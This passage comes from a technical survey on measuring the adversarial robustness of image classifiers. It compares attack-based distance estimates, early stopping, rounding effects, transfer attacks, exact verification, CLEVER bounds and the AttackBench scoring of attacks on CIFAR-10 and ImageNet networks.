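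For the main results, Siedel and colleagues used 500 images and two attacks per image, and kept the smaller perturbation. The second attack was HopSkipJump for ℓ∞, Carlini and Wagner's for ℓ2 and the elastic-net attack for ℓ1. These are the mean distances:

| Network | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 0.146 | 0.0052 |
| Robust | 7.67 | 0.305 | 0.0102 |
| Adversarially trained | not reported | 1.78 | not reported |

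(They also computed CLEVER scores as estimates of a lower bound, but these proved unreliable.)

### Two distances and one budget

The robust network's mean adversarial distance is about twice the standard network's in every norm. But under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy is 1.4% for the robust network and 0% for the standard one. Siedel and colleagues conclude that adversarial distance is more informative than robust accuracy, at least for comparing models with similar robust accuracy.

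The two networks look alike at 8/255 because almost every image has an adversarial example well within that budget. The budget equals 0.031, six times the standard network's mean distance and three times the robust network's.

We can show from the published figures that a smaller budget would have separated the networks. The mean distance equals the area under the robustness curve, so the robust network's curve has 0.0050 more area. Only 1.4% of its images have a measured distance above 8/255, or 0.031. The attack can move a pixel by at most 500 × 0.0003 = 0.15, so those images contribute at most 0.014 × (0.15 − 0.031), or about 0.0017, beyond that budget. At least 0.0033 of the extra area therefore lies between budgets of 0 and 0.031. Averaged over that range, the gap in measured robust accuracy is at least ten percentage points, so it must be at least that large at some budget below 8/255.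 The customary budget of 2/255, or 0.0078, lies between the two mean distances and would have been a natural one to test.

The result is therefore evidence against using a single, badly chosen budget, not against robust accuracy itself. With the mean distance, nobody has to guess a suitable budget beforehand. But for someone who needs protection from an attacker with a budget of 8/255, the two networks are nearly equally useless.

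### Whether PGD and AutoAttack can measure distance

Siedel and colleagues call AutoAttack and the toolbox's PGD variants inapplicable to adversarial distance. This is true of the implementations they tested, but PGD itself can be used for this purpose, since their own attack is PGD with a check after each step. AutoAttack can also be used if the evaluator repeats it at several budgets.

Their method never searches for a closer adversarial example after the first label change. The second attack partly makes up for this, because HopSkipJump, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the elastic-net attack all continue after a success. Bisection towards the original image would also have removed most of the remaining overshoot with a few extra evaluations per image.

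On the adversarially trained network, both attacks failed on 4% of the images. Siedel and colleagues gave each of these images the largest distance found for any other image. This keeps the hardest images in the mean, but their true distances could be larger than the assigned value, because neither attack found an adversarial example at that distance. Since 4% of the images are affected, each extra 1.0 in the assigned distance would add 0.04 to the mean of 1.78.

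### The same attack with and without stopping

A comparison between different attacks cannot isolate the stopping rule, because the attacks also differ in their losses, steps and norms. *PGD-Imp* provides a cleaner test. It starts from ordinary PGD and adds two changes, separately and together. One is early stopping. The other replaces PGD's fixed steps with steps that start small and grow, with lengths that add up to the budget. The test used the ImageNet network ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

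| Steps | Stopping rule | Average number of steps | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Full run | 100 | 100% | 2.44 |
| Fixed | Early stop | 9.9 | 100% | 1.60 |
| Growing | Full run | 100 | 99.9% | 1.75 |
| Growing | Early stop | 56.3 | 99.9% | 0.86 |

Early stopping reduced the mean perturbation by 34% with fixed steps and by 51% with growing steps, without changing either success rate. Both results agree with the earlier derivation. The reduction was larger with growing steps, probably because the attack was still taking fairly small steps when it crossed the boundary.

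A further test suggests that increasing the step size during the attack contributes little. With early stopping, a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 steps, a constant step size gave a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.96. Steps that grew linearly gave 0.89, and steps that shrank linearly gave 1.03. All three are far below the 1.60 obtained with early stopping and ordinary PGD steps, so most of the improvement comes from combining early stopping with short steps. These tests cover only one network, which had no defence against adversarial examples.

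*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) tests how stopping affects measured accuracy. The experiment attacks a network in steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.1 and records two quantities after each step:

- Instantaneous accuracy is the share of images that have their original label at that step.
- Cumulative accuracy is the share of images that have kept their original label at every step so far.

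As the attack continued, cumulative accuracy could only fall, but instantaneous accuracy sometimes rose again because some images returned to their original label. Instantaneous accuracy also levelled off much higher than cumulative accuracy. The paper concludes that an attack with a fixed number of steps is significantly weaker than one that stops when it succeeds.

This conclusion holds only for the last-iterate rule. Under the any-success rule, the same full runs would have given exactly the cumulative accuracy.

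One of the two attacks in this experiment may also bring the original label back, because each step raises the probability of whichever class the network currently gives the lowest probability. Once the network's prediction has changed, the original class could become the least likely one, and the attack would then push the image back towards it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other attack's successes disappeared too, and that attack only raises the loss for a fixed label.

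### Rounding to pixel values

Rounding to 8-bit values can undo an attack that stops just past the boundary, as the two-pixel linear example showed. *PGD-Imp* deals with this by rounding a copy of the current image after each step. If at least one value in the copy differs from the original image by a level or more, the attack checks the copy's label and stops if it is wrong. Otherwise, it continues from the unrounded image, so small changes can accumulate over many steps.

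With a budget of 8 levels, 100 steps and step lengths proportional to the step number, the first 24 steps move a pixel by at most 0.475 levels in total. Rounding erases this movement, and the attack does not check the label during these steps. After step 25, a pixel that has always moved in the same direction has changed by 0.515 levels, which rounds to 1. On ResNet-50, the attack stopped after 34 steps on average, by which time such a pixel would have moved by 0.94 levels.

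The attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of 1,000 images for each of four undefended ImageNet networks. The reported ℓ∞ distance was 1/255 for all four. This is the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, so the ℓ∞ distance cannot rank these networks when the result has to be saved in that format. Their mean ℓ2 distances differed slightly, from 0.89 to 0.99, because the attack had to change more pixels on some networks than on others.

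Rounding would also matter for the CIFAR-10 distances that Siedel and colleagues measured without it. The standard network's mean ℓ2 distance is 0.146. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, would change each by about 0.67 levels. If the rounding errors are uniformly distributed between minus half a level and plus half a level, their combined ℓ2 norm is about 0.063, more than 40% of the distance itself. These errors point in fairly random directions, so many of the perturbed images would probably still be misclassified after rounding. But some that ended very close to the boundary would not, and the perturbations in the rest would have somewhat different norms.

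### Stopping runs that cannot succeed

On a robust network, most of the computation goes into images on which the attack never succeeds, so stopping at the first success saves no time on them. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to stop many of these runs early without changing the measured robust accuracy.

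Their method relies on PGD returning to an earlier iterate. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2 levels. One pixel's gradient always points up, so the pixel reaches +8 and stays there. The loss is highest when a second pixel is at +5, but steps of 2 can only take it to even numbers. Its gradient points up at +4 and down at +6, so the perturbation alternates between (8, 4) and (8, 6) for the rest of the run.

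PGD with a fixed step size computes each new image from the current one alone, so if it reaches the same image twice, it will keep repeating the images in between. The attack has already checked those images and found no misclassification, so further steps cannot produce one. This reasoning holds only if the classifier always gives the same scores for the same image. It does not apply to attacks with momentum or a changing step size, such as Auto-PGD, because their next step depends on more than the current image.

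To detect a repeat, the program stores a short numerical code for each perturbation, which takes far less memory than the perturbation itself. Two different perturbations could have the same code and be mistaken for a repeat, but Doldo and colleagues measured the same robust accuracy with and without cycle detection on all 12 networks they tested.

The networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. Each run had up to 1,000 steps of a quarter of the budget, which was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets. The table shows how many PGD steps cycle detection saved:

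| Dataset | Networks | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2%, 2%, 96%, 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95%, 96% |

On the two CIFAR-100 networks with almost no savings, more than half of the unsuccessful runs used all 1,000 steps without repeating an iterate. Computing time mostly fell by about the same percentage as the number of steps. The largest difference was on one CIFAR-10 network, where the attack took 46% fewer steps but only 35% less time. On those two CIFAR-100 networks, the extra checks made the attack 2% and 0.3% slower.

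The comparison runs already stopped at the first success, so these savings are additional. We can separate the two effects for one ImageNet network, ConvNeXt-L. It classified 38,740 of the 50,000 unaltered images correctly, so full runs on these images would take 38.7 million steps. Stopping at the first success reduced this to 29.1 million. Most of the savings came from using cycle detection to give up on hopeless runs, which reduced the total further to 2.7 million.

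The median successful attack took three steps on 11 of the 12 networks and two on the other. Each step is a quarter of the budget and the attack starts at the original image, so three steps can move a pixel by at most three quarters of the budget. The first success therefore usually gives a tighter bound on the distance than the full budget does, but the bound is coarse because the steps are large.

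A cycle shows that one PGD run will never succeed, but it doesn't show that the image is robust. In the two-pixel example, the classifier might be wrong at (8, 5), which a smaller step could reach. Stopping at a cycle therefore gives the same result as continuing the PGD run, even when that result is wrong. Doldo and colleagues compared their estimates with the scores that RobustBench reports from stronger combinations of attacks. The estimates were within one percentage point of those scores on four of the five ImageNet networks, within three points on CIFAR-10, and within seven on CIFAR-100.

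An evaluator can use the steps saved by stopping early for new random starts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR networks with a total of 500 steps per image. Measured robust accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.34 points on five networks and rose by a few hundredths of a point on the other two. The main practical benefit of stopping early is therefore shorter computing time rather than a stronger attack.

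Doldo and colleagues also report that PGD with cycle detection gave a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of these seven networks. On four of the five, the gap was between 7 and 11.5 points. These gaps are surprisingly large, because in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks, Auto-PGD was stronger than PGD on average, by less than one point. Doldo and colleagues used an existing implementation of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and five runs of 100 steps. Something in that set-up may explain the gaps, so they are not yet good evidence that fixed steps are better.

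### Confidence and transfer to other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it against a target model. The attacker has a good reason to continue past the first misclassification, because the two models' decision boundaries are rarely in exactly the same place. An image that has only just crossed the substitute's boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's.

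Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive how much a perturbation of the substitute model raises the target's loss. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε raises it by

ε · ‖∇L‖₂ · cos θ

Here ∇L is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. When the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attack works as well as a direct attack on the target. When they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the attack has no effect on the target in this approximation, however far it continues.

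Suppose the substitute and target models are both linear, the image is 0.1 from each model's boundary, and the angle between their gradients is 60 degrees (cosine 0.5). An attack that stops at the substitute's boundary moves the image by 0.1, but only 0.05 closer to the target's boundary, so the target still classifies it correctly. If the attack continues in the same direction to just over 0.2, the target misclassifies the image too.

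*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured, on real networks, the distance to the source model's decision boundary and the extra distance needed to reach the target's. In one test with an adversarially trained target, the minimum distance to the source's boundary was 1.64, and the total distance to the target's was below 5. A perturbation of size 5 was therefore large enough to cross both boundaries, while one that stopped at about 1.64 would typically have crossed only the source's.

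The region of wrong answers may also be small and specific to one model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) plotted the decision regions of several networks and found a small region of misclassified images near the original on only one of them. The paper suggests that this partly explains why adversarial examples with small perturbations exist but transfer poorly when the attacker accepts any wrong class. An attack that stops at its first success may well end in such a region.

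The contribution of confidence itself is less clear. Demontis and colleagues call it widely acknowledged that attacks with higher confidence transfer better, and they therefore design their own attacks to maximise confidence. But such attacks usually also have larger perturbations. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the adversarial example lies relative to the two models' decision boundaries. On this view, high confidence on the substitute helps only if it means the image has also crossed the target's boundary.

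Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see the target model, and so trains a substitute on similar data and alters a malicious file to lower the substitute's score. This can lead to inputs unlike any in the training data, for which the substitute's score is a poor predictor of the target's. They therefore add a term to the objective that favours inputs resembling known harmless files. The attack may then need a larger change to reach the same score, but its success on the substitute is more likely to carry over to the target.

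Transfer also matters to evaluators who use a substitute model to get around gradient masking. If their attack stops at the substitute's boundary, it may miss adversarial examples on the target and lead them to overestimate its robustness. If it continues, it may succeed more often, but the perturbation will be a loose upper bound on the target's adversarial distance. In the linear example, an attack that continued to 0.5 would fool the target at five times the true distance of 0.1. The evaluator could then bisect back towards the original image using only the target's labels, which would reduce the bound to 0.2. Reducing it further would require a direction other than the substitute's.

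## How close attack estimates come to the true distance

Attacks give upper bounds on the adversarial distance. To learn how loose those bounds are, researchers compare them with lower bounds or with exact distances, which they can compute only for small networks.

### Computing the exact distance

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example within a chosen radius ε or proves that there is none. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) express this problem as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables are the pixels of the perturbed image and the values inside the network. The constraints keep every pixel valid and within ε of its original value, reproduce the network's arithmetic layer by layer, and require some wrong class to outscore the correct one. Any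 solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists certifies the image at ε.

The linear layers are already linear constraints, but each ReLU unit needs a switch. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output y and its switch a, which is 0 or 1, must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, so the unit is on. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, so the unit is off. A network with k such units has up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations. The solver can discard many combinations at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with k.

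Bisection over the radius then gives the distance. It works like the binary search over PGD budgets, except that a negative answer now proves there is no adversarial example within that radius, so both ends of the interval are reliable. If the search starts from an adversarial example at 0.042, six runs of the verifier narrow the interval to less than 0.001. Tjeng and colleagues' solver can also minimise the norm directly.

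In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. In practice, the time depends less on the total number of units than on how many could be either on or off within that radius. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate bounds on each unit's input, then leave out the on/off variable for any unit that is always on or always off.

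Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 units. A network trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss had an average of 121 undecided units per image, meaning units that the bounds could not fix as on or off, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. A network trained on PGD examples had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds. On the first network, bounds alone settled more than 95% of the images, without the solver having to try any unit as on or off. Using bounds to decide most units also allowed them to verify a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, of which only about 1,900 were undecided.

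### Carlini and Wagner's attack against the exact minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used an earlier verifier, Reluplex, to test Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 units and an accuracy of 97%. They took ten images and aimed at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, which gave 90 searches per norm, and did the same on a version of the network with adversarial training. Each search started from the attack's perturbation and bisected to within 0.001. Many ran out of time, and the table covers those that finished:

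| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Mean attack distance | Mean exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage improvements of the individual searches. In the bottom row this average is 6.3%, although the mean distance falls by only about 1%, so the largest relative errors must have been on short distances.

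The errors were also uneven. In many searches, the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had settled in a local minimum in these cases. If they first moved the image slightly towards the true closest adversarial example, the attack found it, but random moves helped little. This is the detour from the earlier derivation, and continuing the attack after its first success did not remove it.

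Poor estimates also tended to occur together. On the adversarially trained network, the exact ℓ∞ distances for the digit 9 were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. For such an image, the smallest of the attack's nine distances would probably be too large as well.

The unfinished searches limit what we can conclude from these averages. On the standard network, the mean ℓ∞ attack distance was 0.042 for the finished searches but 0.063 for all 90. The verifier therefore finished mostly the searches with shorter attack distances, and the attack's error at longer distances is unknown.

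The attack did much better at comparing the two networks. Reluplex finished 35 of the ℓ∞ searches on both networks, and the mean exact distance in these searches rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, a factor of 4.2. The attack's mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both means by a similar proportion, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. It is less dependable for individual searches. Adversarial training reduced the exact distance in seven of the 35, by 12.8% on average, and a change of that size is hard to distinguish from the attack's typical error.

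### PGD against exact robust accuracy

Tjeng and colleagues decided every image in the MNIST test set for five networks. Their results allow a direct comparison of PGD's estimate with the true robust accuracy in ℓ∞:

| Training method | Budget | PGD estimate | True robust accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable bound | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
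| Provable bound | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| Provable bound | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| Provable bound | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

Each row is for a different network, trained for roughly that row's budget, so the error may grow because of the training as well as the budget.

Tjeng and colleagues also grouped test images by exact distance and ran PGD on each from one random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. When the nearest adversarial example is only just inside the ball, adversarial examples probably fill very little of it, so few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have its closest adversarial examples just inside the budget, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

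These experiments predate AutoAttack, which would probably have found some of the missing examples. They still show that PGD can be wrong by almost ten points on a small network with no deliberate gradient masking.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier could not decide every image in the time allowed, but it narrowed the true robust accuracy to a small range. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, PGD estimated robust accuracy at 51.8% for one network, and the true value is between 49.8% and 50.2%. At 8/255, PGD estimated 23.5% for the network with 107,496 units, and the true value is between 22.4% and 22.7%.

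Certified lower bounds can be much further from the true distance than attack estimates are. Faster, incomplete verifiers replace each undecided ReLU with a looser constraint that needs no switch, or use other approximations, so they may fail to certify an image that is robust. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of them with exact distances on ordinary MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. The best certified ℓ∞ radius was on average less than half the true distance. When an attack's estimate is far above the certified bound on a network like these, the true distance is probably much closer to the attack's estimate.

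Certificates are tighter on networks trained for certification. For the network in the first row above, an incomplete method had already certified 94.18% of the images, and the true robust accuracy was 95.62%.

### Several attacks against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, with about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They built nine small networks for each dataset by combining three architectures with three training methods. On every image they tried six attacks and uniform noise, and kept the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation. They then computed the exact distance with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

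The mean attack distance was 4.1% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.2% above on CIFAR-10. A faster set of attack settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer and did almost as well, at 4.7% and 2.0%. On CIFAR-10, 98% of the distances were within 1/255 of the exact value. That margin may be large relative to the distances being measured, since Siedel and colleagues found that the mean distance on an undefended CIFAR-10 network can be little more than 1/255.

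The percentages describe the best result from seven methods, including some that keep searching after a success, so they do not measure any one attack or stopping rule. Marro and Lombardi also had to exclude cases where the verifier failed to prove the minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If those cases resemble the unfinished searches of Carlini and colleagues, they include many of the longer distances.

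Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack need not be exact as long as its error is predictable. If an attack's distances were always 10% too high, dividing them by 1.1 would give the exact distances. They fitted a straight line relating attack distances to exact ones, and on average it explained 99.2% of the variance for MNIST and 99.7% for CIFAR-10.

Even with a high R², errors on individual images can be large. If the exact distances have a standard deviation of 0.05, an R² of 0.99 leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.005, which is half the distance for an image whose exact distance is 0.01. Correcting the distances may bring them closer to the exact values on average, but a corrected distance is no longer a valid upper bound.

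### A distance with a bounded error

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, use a cruder estimate of the ℓ2 distance but derive a limit on its error. For each rival class, they compute the gradient of the score gap once, at the original image. They then follow that direction in a straight line and use bisection to find where it crosses the boundary. The estimate t is the shortest of these lengths. Like any successful perturbation, it gives an upper bound. The new result is a lower bound for images close enough to the boundary:

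t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t

Here d is the true distance and ρ is a constant between √2 and 2. Brau and colleagues recommend a ρ of about 1.461, which gives the largest region where they can guarantee the result. With this ρ, if t is 0.2, the true distance is between 0.137 and 0.2.

The proof relies on a smooth boundary being almost flat at close range. When the image is near the boundary, the gradient at the image is almost at right angles to it, so a straight line along the gradient is not much longer than the shortest route. Further away, the boundary may curve or the gradient may point elsewhere, so the limit on the error holds only within some distance σ of the boundary. An evaluator can use this limit without knowing d, because d is at most t and is therefore below σ whenever t is.

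The proof assumes that the score function is smooth, that its gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary, and that the boundary does not extend to infinity. ReLU networks are not smooth because their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off. Brau and colleagues answer that we can treat a real network as a rounded version of a smooth function. This is plausible, but the smooth function may have to bend very sharply where the gradients jump, which would make σ small.

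The proved lower limit on σ is proportional to the smallest gradient near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative there. For a linear classifier, the second derivative is zero, so σ is unlimited. For a deep network, nobody can compute these two quantities in practice, so Brau and colleagues estimate σ from test images as the smallest distance at which t exceeds ρd. With the recommended ρ, the estimate is 0.59 for an MNIST network and 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 network. They take the "true" distance for each image to be the smallest distance found by three attacks. This may be too large, in which case the estimate of σ may be too large as well.

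The bound was tested with four attacks limited to perturbations of size t/ρ. In MNIST and a set of traffic-sign photographs, no attack succeeded on an image within the estimated σ. In CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, attacks succeeded on a few such images. The theorem may be correct, but it cannot certify an individual image when σ is estimated.

The value t is often a worse estimate of the true distance than the distances other attacks find. On CIFAR-10 images close to the boundary, t averaged 0.483, compared with 0.346 for DeepFool and 0.283 for the best of the three attacks.

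### CLEVER

CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation without running an attack. Let g be the correct class's score minus a rival's, so g is positive while the correct class scores higher. Suppose the norm of g's gradient (the dual norm, as before) never exceeds L within a ball of radius R around the image. A perturbation of size r within this ball can then lower g by at most L·r, so it cannot bring g to zero unless r is at least g/L, with g measured at the original image. The bound is the smallest g/L over all rivals, capped at R.

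This would be a proof if L were known. CLEVER estimates it in three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random points in the ball, compute the gradient's norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for many batches to get a list of maxima. The recommended settings use 500 batches of 1,024 points.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list and take its upper end as L.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, under which the maxima of large random samples can follow only three families of distributions. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end point. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes estimating L as estimating this end point.

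For the two-pixel linear classifier from earlier, with a score of 0.5 and weights of 3 and 4, the gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 7 everywhere. CLEVER gives 0.5/7, or 0.0714, which is the exact ℓ∞ distance. If the norm rose to 20 in a narrow strip near the image and none of the random points landed there, CLEVER would still give 0.0714, but the true L of 20 would support a bound of only 0.5/20, or 0.025.

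In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Ian Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and that gradient masking makes the estimate too high. Suppose, for example, that a network first rounds its input to a few coarse levels. The network's outputs then change in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere between them, so L comes out as zero and only R limits the CLEVER score. Gradient attacks also fail on such a network, so the supposed lower bound and the attack's upper bound would both be too high, and an evaluator who compared them might see no conflict.

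Later that year, CLEVER's developers dealt with part of this problem in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They combined CLEVER with an existing technique for getting around masking, which replaces a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding, with a differentiable approximation in the gradient calculation. They demonstrated this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The technique works if the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient and can approximate it, but L is still an estimate from random samples. They also derived a bound for twice-differentiable functions, but it too depends on an estimated quantity.

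Siedel and colleagues tested CLEVER on ordinary networks by comparing its scores with the smallest perturbations their attacks found. In ℓ2, about 15 to 18% of the scores were above the distance to a known adversarial example. In ℓ∞, 54% of the scores were too high for the network trained on randomly altered images. Its mean score was 0.0128 and its mean attack distance was 0.0102, so the supposed lower bound was on average 25% above a valid upper bound. The true failure rate may be higher, because a score can be below the attack's distance and still above the true one. This network was not designed to mask gradients, so CLEVER can fail without the gradient masking that Goodfellow described.

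Brau and colleagues also compared CLEVER with their own bound, t/ρ, on images within their estimated σ. CLEVER's score exceeded the best known distance on 32% to 67% of the images, depending on the dataset, while t/ρ did so on less than 1%. But they allowed CLEVER only 20 gradient evaluations per class, compared with the recommended 512,000. They had also chosen σ so that t/ρ would hold on 60% of the test images, which partly explains the bound's low failure rate. The comparison is a fair test of CLEVER as a quick method, but it gives little evidence of CLEVER's accuracy with the recommended number of evaluations.

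### Verification with an ℓ0 budget

Certifying a network against changes to a few pixels is difficult because the attacker can choose which pixels to change. An attacker can choose three pixels from a 784-pixel image in about 80 million ways, and six in about 316 trillion. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier that uses branch-and-bound, a method that tries to rule out a large group of possibilities at once and splits the group only if that fails. The verifier skips images that have a known adversarial example within the allowed number of pixel changes.

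The table gives its results for 100 images on a network with 512 neurons, alongside those of a version of CoVerD, an earlier ℓ0 verifier:

| Pixels changed | No known adversarial example | Certified by FocusBranch | Certified by CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| up to 4 | 72 | 70 | 67 |
| up to 5 | 57 | 52 | 30 |
| up to 6 | 46 | 29 | 13 |

The network classifies all 100 unaltered images correctly, so the second and third columns are upper and lower bounds on its robust accuracy. At three pixels the bounds are equal, so robust accuracy is exactly 90%. At six pixels it is between 29% and 46%. The new verifier clearly improves on CoVerD, but even in 2026, and for a very small network, 17 of the 100 images remain undecided when six pixels can change.

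### From small networks to large ones

For large networks, *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring adversarial density, which is easier to measure than distance. Adversarial density is the share of inputs within a given radius that the classifier gets wrong. The paper's program tests random inputs until it can determine, with a chosen probability of error, whether the density is below a threshold. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so the network's size matters little.

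Baluta and colleagues define adversarial hardness as the largest radius at which the density of adversarial examples stays below a suitably low threshold, and they distinguish it from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They report that hardness correlates strongly with the distances that attacks find. Hardness may help to rank large networks, but it gives no lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If one input in a trillion within the ball is adversarial, random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

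It is uncertain whether the small errors found on small networks carry over to large ones. The networks that Marro and Lombardi tested had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. ImageNet also has many more pixels per image and many more classes, and the earlier examples from Melamed and colleagues show that an attack can fail because it never tries the right class.

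There is also a selection effect, because attacks should do well on the networks that researchers can check. A verifier works quickly when few ReLU units can switch within the ball, which means the network is close to linear there and the gradient is a good guide to the boundary. Attacks can still do poorly on such networks, since PGD's error of nearly ten points was on a network with only about 173 undecided units out of 4,804.

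Carlini and colleagues argue that verifying small networks is a useful test of defences, because a defence that fails on large networks will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure. Success on the small network adds some confidence in the defence, but it does not bound the size of the smallest adversarial perturbations on the large network. Adversarial training passed this test in their experiment.

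## Comparing attacks and defences over the whole robustness curve

For a network too large for exact computation, nobody knows how far an attack's distances exceed the true ones. Researchers can run many attacks on the same images and, for each image, use the smallest distance any of them finds as an estimate of the true one.

### Equal limits for every attack

*AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks in this way. Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, with each forward or backward pass counting as one query. DDN and FMN need one of each per step, so they can run for at most 1,000 steps.

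The benchmark puts a wrapper around the network to enforce the limit without editing any attack's code. The wrapper counts the passes, and after the 2,000th it returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress. It also stores the closest adversarial example that appears during the run, whatever the attack itself returns, which applies the smallest-success rule to every attack. An attack that stops at its first success still leaves its remaining queries unused.

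Fixed-budget attacks such as Auto-PGD need a search over perturbation budgets. In ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has had both a failure and a success, then bisects. Ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200. Carlini and Wagner's attack must fit its search over weights into the same 2,000 queries, while its default settings use 180,000, so a low score for that attack may mean only that it is slow.

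### A score based on area

The smallest distance for each image gives the best known robustness curve. The benchmark scores an attack on a network by comparing areas:

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best known curve. An attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ has an area of ρ₀ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1.

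Suppose the best known distances for the five images from earlier are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, and an attack returns 0, 3, 5, 12 and 20. Then ρ₀ is 0.8, ε₀ is 14 and ρ₀ε₀ is 11.2. A* is the mean of the best distances, 6. The area ends at ε₀, so the attack's last distance counts as 14 instead of 20, and A is 34/5 = 6.8. The score is (11.2 − 6.8)/(11.2 − 6) = 4.4/5.2, or about 85%.

A failed attack also counts as ε₀ on that image, so an attack cannot improve its score by failing on hard images. But the hardest image strongly affects the scale. If the best known distance for the fifth image were 100 and the attack found it, the same errors on the other images would give a score of 98.6%, even though the second image's distance would still be 50% too large. Differences of a few tenths of a point near 100% can therefore matter.

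### Which attacks come closest

The benchmark averages each attack's score over five CIFAR-10 networks, and over four ImageNet networks for a smaller selection of attacks. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Norm | Attack | Success rate | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 100% | 98.4% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 100% | 92.9% |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD | 100% | 92.9% |
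| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 100% | 97.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Fast gradient sign method | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% |

(σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack for ℓ0 only. PDPGD, short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, is a minimum-norm attack for all four norms.)

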